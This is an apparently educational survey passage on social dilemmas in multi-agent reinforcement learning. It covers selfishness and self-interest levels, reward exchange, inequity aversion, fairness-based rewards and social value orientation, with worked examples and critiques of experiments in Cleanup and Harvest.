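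The two measures don't always agree:

| Game | Selfishness level | Weight on others it implies | Self-interest level | Weight on others it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium for egoists, so the selfishness level is zero. The self-interest level also requires ruling out mutual defection, which takes a weight of 1/3 by the Stag Hunt theorem.

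Greed and fear explain all the values in the table. In these two-player games, overcoming greed requires a weight of (T − R)/(T − S), and overcoming fear requires (P − S)/(T − S). The self-interest level depends on the larger of the two, while the selfishness level depends only on greed. The measures agree on the running Prisoner's Dilemma because its greed and fear are both 1. If mutual defection gave each player 1.5 instead of 1, the selfishness level would stay at 1/2, but the self-interest level would drop to 5/8.

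In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) prove a formula for the selfishness level, which is (T − R)/(2R − T) when there is greed and zero otherwise. The formula holds for games where S is 0; for other games, the denominator is 2R − T − S. Adding group welfare, weighted by this level, to each player's payoff removes every reason to defect from a Prisoner's Dilemma only if P is no larger than T − R. Otherwise the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which two learners can still end up both defecting.

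The stricter measure seems more useful for independent learners because they can miss a good equilibrium. Willis and colleagues object to the selfishness level for this reason. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but rejected this because the weight needed is often infinite. For example, suppose two players earn 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can gain by switching alone, so this remains an equilibrium however much they care about the total.

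Because s* is strict, it can require more concern for others than a particular group of agents needs. For example, two egoists who trust each other will cooperate in a stag hunt without any concern for each other.

### Larger groups

Whether a dilemma gets harder as the group grows depends on how the benefits of cooperation are shared. In Apt and Schäfer's Prisoner's Dilemma for n players, a cooperator pays a cost and gives a benefit to every other player. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the selfishness level falls from 1/2 for two players to 1/11 for five, because each cooperator helps four others instead of one. In a public goods game, by contrast, players contribute to a fund that is multiplied by a fixed factor and split equally among them. If the fund triples, the selfishness level rises from 0.2 for five players to about 0.49 for a hundred, because each contributor gets back a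 smaller share of its contribution.

Willis and colleagues extend the running Prisoner's Dilemma to n agents by having each agent play one action against all its co-players and averaging the results. The self-interest level is then 3/(n + 2), which is 3/4 for two agents, 3/7 for five and about 0.03 for a hundred. At every group size, a co-player's point counts for exactly 1/3 as much as the agent's own. The share an agent keeps falls only because the remainder is divided among more co-players, so the low level for a hundred agents does not mean that each must give up nearly all concern for itself.

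Equal sharing can also make agents give away more than necessary. Suppose three agents stand in a circle and each one's cooperation gives 3 points to the next agent only. Equal sharing resolves the dilemma if each agent keeps no more than 3/5 of its reward. If each agent instead gives only to the agent whose cooperation benefits it, all three can keep 3/4. Willis and colleagues use the term "general self-interest level" for the largest share that agents can keep when targeted transfers like these resolve the dilemma.

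Some games have no finite selfishness level. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each player chooses what fraction of a resource to use and receives a payoff equal to that fraction times the fraction left unused. The total payoff is highest when the players use half the resource between them. Suppose two players use a quarter each, and one of them increases its use to 0.26. Its payoff rises by 0.0024, while the total falls by only 0.0001, a ratio of 24. The ratio grows without limit as the increase gets smaller, so however much weight a player puts on the total, some small increase still benefits it.

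As Apt and Schäfer conclude, no stake in the group's welfare will get these players to choose exactly the best outcome. But at α = 1, the two players' equilibrium already gives them 98% of the best total, compared with 89% for egoists. Where cooperation comes in degrees, as in the grid games, a dilemma can look hopeless if only the best outcome counts as solving it, even when a modest weight on others would bring the players close to it.

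### Finding the threshold by training

A grid game has no payoff table to solve. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, therefore estimated s* by training agents and watching when their behaviour changed. They used three games from Melting Pot: Commons Harvest and Clean Up with seven agents, and Externality Mushrooms with five. The method has three stages:

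1. Train one agent alone, then add players one at a time, with every agent learning from its own points. The agents learn how the game works before they face much conflict, and end up as practised egoists.
2. Continue training these egoists while lowering s in steps, until every agent's points count equally for everyone.
3. Repeat all this with five random seeds, find the s with the highest average collective return, and take the largest s whose return is not statistically worse.

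Each step of the first two stages lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 time steps each. The statistical comparison used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single reference group.

The test is deliberately hard because the agents begin as egoists. If they abandon established selfish play at some value of s, cooperation at that value probably doesn't depend on a lucky start.

In the first stage, groups of two to four egoists in Commons Harvest kept the orchard going with all five random seeds, but groups of five or more stripped it. The more players share the loss from slower regrowth, the less of it falls on the agent that picks the apple.

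The table shows the collective returns around the threshold once the agents began to share, with the standard deviation across seeds after the ± sign:

| Share kept (s) | Value of a co-player's apple relative to one's own | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1/3 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 2/5 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 1/2 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 3/5 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

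Willis and colleagues estimate that s* is at least 0.29 and below 0.33 in Commons Harvest, and at least 0.25 and below 0.29 in Clean Up. With seven agents and s = 0.29, the remaining 0.71 is split among six co-players, so each receives about 0.12 of every apple the agent eats, or 2/5 of what the agent keeps. The smallest tested value of a co-player's apple, relative to the agent's own, that was enough was therefore 2/5 in Commons Harvest and 1/2 in Clean Up. The true thresholds may be a little lower, between these values and the next ones tested.

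The evidence for Commons Harvest is strong, since the return nearly doubles from one row to the next. The Clean Up estimate is much less secure. At s = 0.29 the agents earned 90% of the best return, with a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues counted this as worse because their cut-off was 0.1. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, both games would have had the same estimate, so the experiment provides little evidence that either game requires more concern for others.

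The thresholds may not hold in other versions of the games. In Guo and colleagues' SocialJax experiments, agents that valued a co-player's point half as much as their own also earned the highest return in Clean Up, but in open Commons Harvest they earned much less than agents trained on a common reward. The map, the number of agents and the training method can all change the result.

The best return found in training may also fall short of the best possible return. In Commons Harvest, seven agents never earned as much together as a single trained agent earned alone. Willis and colleagues remark that, with a fully common reward, all seven would gain if one harvested and the other six sat in an empty corner. The method therefore estimates how much sharing agents need to reach the level of cooperation this algorithm can learn.

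In a recording of one seed of Clean Up, three agents that did not yet share rewards cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared and came back only when the apples stopped growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time. It ate no apples and received all its reward from the others' harvests.

### Agents without selfish habits

As a check, Willis and colleagues then took seven agents that had only played the game alone and trained them together at a fixed s, without adding players gradually. Pure egoists again failed to cooperate. Agents trained at s* and agents with a common reward both cooperated, but the groups at s* earned the most in both games.

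Agents also learned to cooperate at a value of s slightly above the estimated range, but more slowly. A game can thus have two thresholds, one for agents that are still learning how to behave and a lower one for agents that must unlearn selfish behavior. The Stag Hunt has the same pattern, since its outcome also depends on the agents' starting behavior. Willis and colleagues recommend the lower threshold because a selfish equilibrium may still exist at higher values of s, even if these agents never settled into one.

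The gap may also arise because a policy trained selfishly for a long time explores too little to discover that cooperation now earns more reward. In that case, s* would overstate how much sharing the game itself requires. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from the effect of a second equilibrium.

### Externality Mushrooms

In the third game, agents eat mushrooms of different colours:

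| Colour | Effect of eating one | Reward to the eater, with five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 point for the eater | 1 |
| Green | 2 points shared among everyone | 0.4 |
| Blue | 3 points shared among the others | 0 |
| Orange | destroys red mushrooms | none from sharing |

Lowering s reduced the collective return slightly, even though an egoist seems to have good reason to eat only red mushrooms.

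Willis and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to look for the reason. Their cooperators were agents from the first stage of training, which had learned from their own points alone but ate more of the mushrooms that benefit the group. Their defectors were new egoists trained in the full group of five from the start, which ate almost only red mushrooms. The group's total score was highest with one defector, so the game failed their requirement that each additional cooperator raise the total. More importantly, an agent generally scored higher itself if it cooperated.

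Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats a green one gets only 0.4 points immediately, but it also adds to the supply of green mushrooms, and it earns another 0.4 whenever any of the five agents eats one. The learning algorithm has trouble connecting those later points to the original choice because they arrive many steps afterwards and through other agents' actions.

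Adding players one at a time avoids this problem. An agent on its own receives 2 points from a green mushroom and 1 from a red, so it learns to prefer green. With two players, both colours give the eater the same reward. With five, green gives the eater less at first, but the agents are already in the habit of eating it and continue to benefit from doing so.

When egoistic agents do badly as a group, their interests may conflict, or they may have failed to learn what is good for themselves. A larger weight on others addresses only the conflict. It may even make learning harder by making the reward noisier, which is how Willis and colleagues explain the slight drop. An experimenter who had trained egoists only in the full group would have seen low returns and probably concluded that the game was a dilemma.

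### The selfishness level over many steps

Roesch and colleagues use a different method for games that last many steps, so far only with two players. They look for critical states, which are points in the game where the choice between a cooperative and a defecting policy forms a social dilemma. Each critical state has its own R, P, S and T, which are the returns the policies would earn from there on, and therefore its own selfishness level. The game's selfishness level is the highest of these.

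Suppose a game has two critical states, both with R = 3 and S = 0. T is 4 in the first state, which gives a level of 1/2, and 5.5 in the second, which gives a level of 5. The game then has a level of 5, even if play hardly ever reaches the second state. Roesch and colleagues call this a conservative view. It suits a designer who wants to rule out exploitation everywhere, but it may be a poor guide to how agents usually behave.

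They did not calculate this number for the larger games they tested, because the calculation was too complex. Instead they trained agents in Cleanup and Harvest with values of α set by hand, and found noticeably higher returns at α = 100. At that value a co-player's point counts 100/101 as much as the agent's own, so the agents were learning from a nearly common reward. The experiment supports the claim that concern for the group can help, but does not show how little concern would have been enough. This work contributes the definition and the two-player results. The only measured thresholds for larger games come from the reward-exchange experiments.

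### Concern for others or an agreement to share

A weight of 1/4 on a co-player can mean either that the agent has a built-in concern for the co-player's points or that the two agents have agreed to give each other a quarter of what they earn. If both agents have the concern, each gets the same training reward as it would if both shared their earnings, so it learns in the same way. The rewards differ between the two arrangements when only one agent has the concern or gives away a quarter of its earnings.

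If only the first agent has built-in concern for the other, an egoistic co-player can exploit it. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the first agent then earns 0 points and the co-player earns 4.

Now suppose both agents are egoists, but the first has committed itself to hand over slightly more than 1/3 of its points. It still defects, since two thirds of a larger payoff is better than two thirds of a smaller one. But the co-player now has a reason to cooperate, because cooperating costs it 1 point and earns the first agent 3 more, and it gets slightly more than 1 of those back. The first agent ends up with about 2.67 points and the co-player with about 1.33, so both do better than under mutual defection. Unlike built-in concern, which changes the behavior of the agent that has it, a transfer changes the behavior of its recipient.

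Willis and colleagues prefer transfers because self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt a concern for others but can have a reason to sign a contract. By signing one, two egoists in the Prisoner's Dilemma would each go from 1 point to 3. In a Stag Hunt, however, an agent can also earn more points by caring about a partner that learns. Egoists also will not always sign. In Chicken, an agent that expects its co-player to cooperate can earn 4 points by defecting without a contract, but only 3 with one.

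A contract also needs a currency that all agents value equally and a means of enforcement. Once the contract is binding, it effectively becomes part of the game's rules, and an agent that maximises its own payoff after transfers still counts as egoistic.

In the 2025 experiments, the experimenters set the same s for every agent, and no agent negotiated or signed anything. The thresholds therefore apply to built-in concern for others as much as to contracts, and whether egoists would agree on such a value remains untested. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits, which would give each a stake in the others' future catches. The nations would first have to agree on a share, and each would then have an incentive to under-report its profits.

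## Penalising unequal outcomes

An agent whose reward counts a co-player's points as much as its own gets the same reward whichever of them earns a point. In Cleanup, when pairs were trained on such a reward, one agent cleaned the river while the other ate almost all the apples. A designer who wants a more even division can subtract a penalty from an agent's reward whenever its points differ from its co-players'. Researchers call such an agent inequity-averse.

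### Envy and guilt

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known formula in 1999 to account for experiments in which people do not simply maximise their own payoff. In a dictator game, for example, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger. A selfish player would give nothing, but Hughes and colleagues note that most people give between 10% and 50%.

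In a game with N players, where player i receives the payoff rᵢ, its utility is:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other players. The first penalty grows as others get further ahead of the player, and the second grows as the player gets further ahead of others. Hughes and colleagues treat these penalties as very simple models of envy and guilt, and here the two words refer only to the penalties. The envy weight α is unrelated to the learning rate or the selfishness level.

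Suppose three players earn 8, 5 and 2 points, with α = 1 and β = 0.5:

| Payoff | Envy penalty | Guilt penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.5 × (3 + 6)/2 = 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 5 | 1 × 3/2 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 1 × (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

If the three split the same 15 points equally, each would have a utility of 5. The richest player still prefers the unequal outcome, and would prefer the equal split only if β were above 2/3.

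With two players, guilt puts a positive weight on the co-player's reward only when the agent is ahead. The agent's utility is then (1 − β)·rᵢ + β·rⱼ, which is the weighted sum with a = β. When the agent is behind, its utility is (1 + α)·rᵢ − α·rⱼ, so the co-player's reward lowers the agent's utility, as it does for a competitor.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is therefore worth 4 − 4β, which is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation once β exceeds 1/4. Envy instead strengthens the reason to defect, because a cooperator whose co-player defects gets −4α instead of 0. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any α and β, so guilt can at best turn the game into a Stag Hunt. Envy can promote cooperation only if the players can punish each other.

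### Rewards that arrive at different times

The formula compares payoffs that everyone receives at once. In a grid game, rewards come one apple at a time, and on most steps most agents get nothing. Suppose two agents take turns eating one apple per step. At every step, one has 1 point and the other has 0, so one is penalised for guilt and the other for envy even though they share equally. The gap at each step would also be 1 if one agent ate every apple, so comparing rewards step by step cannot distinguish equal sharing from a monopoly. Comparing totals at the end of the episode could, but the penalty might then arrive 1,000 steps after the behaviour that caused it.

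Hughes and colleagues replaced each player's momentary reward in the comparison with a decaying trace of its past rewards:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ a second number that sets how fast old rewards fade. The agent's training reward at step t is then:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

Both penalties are subtracted, as in the one-shot formula. A misprint in the original paper's guilt term puts a co-player's index on the agent's own trace, but the one-shot formula makes the intended meaning clear.

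When γλ = 0.9, the gap between two agents' traces settles at about 0.53 if they take turns eating apples, but grows to 10 if one agent eats every apple.

Because of the trace, an agent is also penalised more than once for the same lead. Suppose all traces are at zero and one agent eats an apple, the only one anyone eats for a long while. Its guilt penalty is β at that step, 0.9β at the next, and 10β in total. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At that β, the total guilt penalty would be half the apple's value. In a group of five, each envious co-player would lose 12.5 points over the same apple. Fehr and Schmidt also expected envy to outweigh guilt in most people, though Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed.

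### Two routes to cooperation

Guilt acts directly on the defector. A greedy agent in Harvest gets its apples immediately, but the damage to the orchard reduces its rewards much later, so an egoist has trouble connecting the two. Guilt lowers the agent's training reward as soon as it earns more than the others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to an early warning system.

Envy encourages restraint by changing how other agents behave. An agent that leaves apples on the trees falls behind those that don't, and at α = 5 the resulting envy penalty is large. It can close the gap by harvesting as heavily as they do, but fining the leader 50 points closes it much faster. Since the fine reduces the target's environmental reward, even an egoist can learn from it to harvest less.

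Hughes and colleagues first tested each motive in small games where two players sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. Egoists had no reason to press it and didn't. Guilty agents gave apples to the other player, even when this reduced their own supply. Envious agents that started with fewer apples pressed a button that destroyed the other player's, though they gained no points. The same envy penalty can lead an agent to punish overuse of a shared resource or just to reduce what a better-off player has.

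### Which penalty worked where

The main experiments used groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent learned independently but could see every player's trace. Egoistic agents failed to find good outcomes in either game.

| Game | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | much higher collective return with five guilty agents | no improvement |
| Harvest | small improvement with five guilty agents | larger improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

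In the successful Cleanup groups, two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty, because it makes more apples grow for the others. Penalising an agent that stays in the orchard does not make cleaning more attractive.

Harvest requires agents to hold back, and guilt is a noisy guide there because it depends on exactly where the apples are. A fine reaches the offender at the time and place of the offence. But fines also reduce reward, so the collective return rose much less than the number of apples eaten.

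The difference in the number of agents needed follows from the formula. A lone guilty agent among defectors is rarely ahead of anyone, so it rarely incurs a guilt penalty, and if it does cooperate, the others exploit it. A lone envious agent can fine everyone who gets ahead of it.

Hughes and colleagues also give a simplified calculation for the short run, before defection has done any damage. If defectors earn d and cooperators earn c, a guilty defector in a large group with x cooperators among N players loses about β·(d − c)·x/N. The penalty therefore grows with the number of cooperators. But it can exceed the gain of d − c only if β is above 1. They do not state this condition, and they used a β of only 0.05. The calculation also leaves out the trace, which penalises an agent repeatedly for the same lead, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

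To test whether the penalties work as an early warning, they delivered them late. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer protected the apples in Harvest. A late penalty still reduces an agent's total reward for the episode when outcomes are unequal, so if only that total mattered, some of the benefit should have survived. The result supports their view that inequity aversion helps agents assign credit over time, by promptly penalising behaviour whose harm comes later.

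### When equal rewards are a poor sign of cooperation

An inequity-averse agent treats a gap in rewards as evidence that somebody is defecting. One way this can go wrong is that all the agents defect equally. If everyone strips the orchard at the same speed, their reward traces are equal and there is no penalty. When Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Harvest, the egoists emptied the map with an equality score of 0.99 out of 1. Inequity-averse pairs also emptied it, and earned slightly less than the egoists (0.43 points per step compared with 0.49). That comparison used a single random seed, and each agent had one co-player instead of four, so it does not overturn the earlier result.

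Agents can also earn different amounts while cooperating equally, because they differ in ability, role or payoff. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison. The second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
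| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

When both cooperate, the second prisoner is 5 years worse off than the first. If the second defects while the first cooperates, the gap shrinks to 2. The second prisoner's utility is therefore −6 − 5α for cooperating and −5 − 2α for defecting, so envy raises the benefit of defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α. The guilt term doesn't apply to the second prisoner because it is worse off than the first in both cases. No choice of α and β makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Under mutual cooperation, the first prisoner also incurs a guilt penalty of 5β for a gap it didn't cause.

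### Comparing agents with their own best and worst

Demir and colleagues propose judging each agent by its position within its own range of outcomes. In the prison example, each prisoner's worst outcome becomes 0 and their best becomes 1. Mutual cooperation is then worth 0.67 to both, so the gap disappears, while defecting against a cooperator creates a gap of 1. The prisoners still receive their original payoffs, and only the comparison uses the new scale. With this correction, a β above 1 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

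In games with many steps, the agents apply the same idea to their traces:

corrected trace = (current trace − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

A new factor φ also multiplies an agent's envy and guilt weights, so that the designer can hold more powerful agents to a higher standard. Agents now read only the traces of agents in view, rather than seeing everyone's at all times, and pass on their latest estimates of the rest.

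The experiments used a two-player Coin Game and a ten-player version of Harvest, where a beam removes its target for 25 steps instead of fining it. In one version of each game, half the agents earned 0.5 points per item and the other half earned 1.5. In another, all agents earned the same points, but their actions had different effects. For example, some Harvest agents had a wider beam. The baselines were egoistic Q-learners, ordinary inequity-averse agents and agents with a different fairness penalty based on the ratio between their own rewards and the others'.

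In the Coin Game with unequal points, egoists took every coin and their average return fell to about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, but both agents learned to take just their own coins only with the corrected version.

In Harvest, the ordinary penalties caused the harm that the prison example predicts. Low-reward agents with the envy penalty stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Under the ratio penalty, low-reward agents kept playing but aimed their beams at the high-reward ones, because removing those agents narrowed the reward gap. With the corrected penalties, both groups harvested and the targeted attacks stopped. When half the agents had a wider beam, ordinary inequity aversion improved on egoism but left a larger gap between the two types, and the correction removed that gap.

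The results are averages over ten trials of all three changes together, so they don't show how much the new scale contributed by itself. The designer also has to choose φ, which multiplied the envy and guilt weights by between 4 and 13.5 in Demir and colleagues' experiments, depending on the game and the type of agent. Part of this increase compensates for the corrected traces being smaller, but setting φ by agent type also requires knowing in advance which agents have the advantage.

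Measuring agents against their own past also has a drawback. If other agents have always robbed an agent, its "highest so far" is low, so it scores close to 1 on a slightly better day. A rich co-player may then receive no guilt penalty for being far ahead of it.

### Rewarding fairness and welfare together

A penalty on gaps also gives an agent no reason to prefer shared plenty to shared poverty beyond its own points. Several designs build the group's welfare into the same formula. An early one is the reward of Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*:

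reward = (ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

Here uᵢ is agent i's average reward per step so far, ū is the group's average, c is the most an agent can earn in one step and ε is a small constant. The numerator rises with the group's welfare, and the denominator rises when the agent is above or below the average. With c = 1 and ε = 0.1, four agents that average 0.25 points each receive 2.5. If they average 0.05 each, their earnings are just as equal, but each agent receives 0.5.

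Jiang and Lu tested the new reward with four agents that wanted to stand on the same square, which gave 1 point per step to whichever agent occupied it. Among egoists, one agent held the square 88% of the time and another never got it. Agents with the new reward shared it far more evenly, and it was occupied only slightly less of the time. Standing on the square does not damage it, so the task tests how agents divide a fixed resource, not whether they preserve or produce one. The agents' controller, which switched between several policies, also contributed to the result.

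Wei and colleagues, whose pairs shared the cleaning in Cleanup, combined altruism and fairness by bending the weighted sum:

utility = [(1 − a)·(own return)^ρ + a·(co-player's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As before, a is the weight on others. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum, with no concern for fairness (their text gives ρ = 0 for this case, which does not fit the formula). As ρ falls, the lower of the two returns matters more. In Cleanup they used a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, which value 10 points as follows:

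| Own return | Co-player's return | Utility at ρ = 1 | Utility at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 1.7 |

The plain altruist would give everything away. With ρ = 0.2, the agent still prefers its co-player to have more, but it places little value on outcomes in which either agent gets nothing. The agents apply the formula to returns from the current step onwards, whereas inequity-averse agents consider what everyone has already earned.

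These are the results in the version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time:

| Training reward | Points per step, both agents | Equality | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points (egoist) | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both agents' points | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

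Inequity aversion made rewards within the pairs more equal but did not raise their total reward much. According to Wei and colleagues, it worked mainly by getting the free-rider to leave some apples for the cleaner, rather than by increasing cleaning. When the beam always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs with the combined reward, and in three with inequity aversion.

In Harvest, agents trained on the combined reward earned 0.72 points per step, against 0.58 for those trained on the average reward. Altruism accounted for most of this gain. Changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference in groups of five, presumably because agents in Harvest end up with roughly equal outcomes anyway.

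Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use logarithms instead. Each agent maximises

log(own return) + w × sum of log(return) over the other agents

where w is between 0 and 1. At w = 1, every agent pursues what economists call proportional fairness, which amounts to maximising the product of all returns. An extra point for an agent that has 2 counts about ten times as much as one for an agent that has 20. Paying an agent half as much per apple changes its logarithm by a constant and so doesn't affect what anyone prefers. The method therefore avoids one kind of asymmetry that misleads ordinary inequity aversion, though not a fixed handicap such as the extra five years in prison.

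For a two-player dilemma, Xu and colleagues show that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when w is at least (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). The logarithms require positive payoffs, so we add one point to each payoff in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, giving R = 4, P = 2, S = 1 and T = 5. The threshold is then 0.16. Without the logarithms, a co-player's point would have to count for 1/3 as much as the agent's own. The logarithms make exploiting a cooperator less attractive because it leaves the victim with so little.

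But the same feature makes it harder to escape from mutual defection. An agent that switches to cooperating alone halves its return, from 2 points to 1, and the switch is worthwhile for it only if w is at least 0.76. Without logarithms, a w of 1/3 would again be enough. Xu and colleagues' threshold covers only greed, so two learners that start out defecting may need far more concern for each other than it indicates.

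In Cleanup with seven agents, groups trained with w = 1 collected about 120 apples per episode, while groups trained on the plain sum of returns collected about 40. With the plain sum, only two agents learned to harvest, and the rest cleaned or did nothing, much as in the lazy agent problem. The Gini index was close to 0.8 (an equality of about 0.2). With w = 1, all seven agents collected similar numbers of apples.

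Easier learning may explain this result as much as fairness does. The logarithm divides each co-player's influence on the update by that co-player's expected return, and Xu and colleagues point out that this greatly reduces the weight of other agents' rewards. In another comparison, w = 0.7 gave the highest return and w = 1 the lowest, which also suggests that agents learned better when their own results counted for more. The experiments covered one game, with 100-step episodes and 300,000 training steps, and had no inequity-averse baseline, so they do not show whether logarithms work better than envy and guilt.

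### Guilt fitted to human data

Experimenters chose the weights in all these rewards by hand or by trying out many values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to derive a weight from human data instead. They used a public data set from a study in which 40 participants lay in a brain scanner and chose between a safe payment and a lottery. Sometimes the choice also determined a partner's payment, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

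The guilt weight is how much more a participant's happiness drops after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, made the choice. Mehta and Shah call their method "neurally grounded", but they fitted the weight to the happiness ratings, not the brain signals. Their estimate was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39. A conventional 95% interval would run from about −13 to 16, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with more than ten times the estimate. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption.

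They then trained two agents that took turns choosing between a safe payment and a lottery for both of them. After a risky choice, the chooser's training reward, before rescaling, was

own payment − w × (amount by which the partner's payment fell short of the lottery's average)

with no penalty if the partner did not fall short. Four values of w gave these results:

| Guilt weight (w) | Share of safe choices |
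|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 (fitted) | 46% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48% |

A larger penalty for a partner's losses made the agents more cautious on the partner's behalf, which suggests that the reward works. The evidence for the fitted value is much weaker, because Mehta and Shah trained with one random seed and tried no weight above 1.118. A slightly higher weight might have matched people better. The weight also changes meaning between the two stages. It is first measured in points on a happiness scale for each bad outcome, then used to multiply an amount of money.

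Their measure of similarity to people compares only the overall share of safe choices. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would be closer to the human figure than the agents with the fitted weight are. A more demanding test would check whether agents and people take the same risks in the same lotteries.

The penalty also differs from the guilt in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. It applies when the partner receives less than an expected amount, even if the chooser's own lottery ticket did worse. This is closer to responsibility for a bad result than to dislike of inequality.

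Only the chooser's action counts in each round, and the agents see the current options but not what happened in earlier rounds. So a partner can't free-ride on the chooser's restraint, and neither agent can repay a favour or punish a selfish choice. The guilty agents in Cleanup needed a whole group of their kind because egoists would have exploited them. Because the lottery has no free-riding, it can't be used to test whether a weight taken from people would survive such exploitation.

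## Groups whose members care about others to different degrees

In most of the experiments so far, either all the agents in a group had the same concern for others or a single prosocial agent joined a group of egoists. People vary more than that. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and someone else. They measure it by having one person decide alone how to divide money. For example, the person might choose between two options, $100 for themselves and $10 for a stranger, or $85 for each. Choosing the second option means giving up $15 so that the stranger gets $75 more. Because the stranger makes no decision, the choice reflects the person's preference, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma it could also depend on what they expect the other player to do.

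An angle can express how much a person cares about another's outcome relative to their own. On a graph with the person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, it is the angle between the horizontal axis and a line from the origin towards the division the person likes best. At 0° only their own outcome matters to them, at 45° both matter equally, and at 90° only the other's matters, while a competitor has a negative angle.

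### A penalty for missing a target

McKee and colleagues turned this angle into a training reward in 2020. At each step, the agent compares its own recent reward with the average of its co-players' recent rewards:

observed angle = arctan(co-players' average reward / own reward)

training reward = own environmental reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|

The target angle is the agent's orientation, and w sets the size of the penalty for missing it. The rewards in the first line are smoothed over time, as for inequity-averse agents.

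Suppose an agent's smoothed reward is 3 and its four co-players average 1. The observed angle is arctan(1/3), or about 18°. If the target is 90°, the agent misses it by 72°, which is 1.25 radians. With w = 0.2, and assuming that the formula uses radians, the penalty is 0.25 points for that step. Other cases work the same way:

| Own recent reward | Co-players' average | Observed angle | Penalty at target 0° | at 45° | at 90° |
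|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 18° | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 45° | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 3 | 72° | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 10 | 18° | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The first and last rows have the same penalties because the angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards. A 45° agent therefore gets no penalty when everyone is equally poor, and its own points are its only reason to prefer everyone being equally rich. In practice it is close to an inequity-averse agent whose envy and guilt have similar weights.

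A 90° agent, which McKee and colleagues call altruistic, still receives its own environmental reward in full, so it is not selfless either. Suppose its smoothed reward is 0, its co-players' smoothed rewards average 3, and it eats an apple. It gains 1 point, but its observed angle drops from 90° to 72°, which reduces its reward by 0.06 points per step. All the smoothed rewards fade at the same rate, so the angle stays at 72° until somebody earns something again. If the co-players' next apples bring the angle back up in fewer than about 15 steps, the agent gains more from eating than it loses.

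The formula makes a 0° agent slightly worse for its co-players than an egoist, because it penalizes the agent whenever they earn anything. A true egoist in the sense used here would have w = 0.

### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play episodes of 1,000 steps, so each agent's co-players kept changing. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch permanently stops producing apples when an agent eats the last apple in it. Agents could fine each other in both games.

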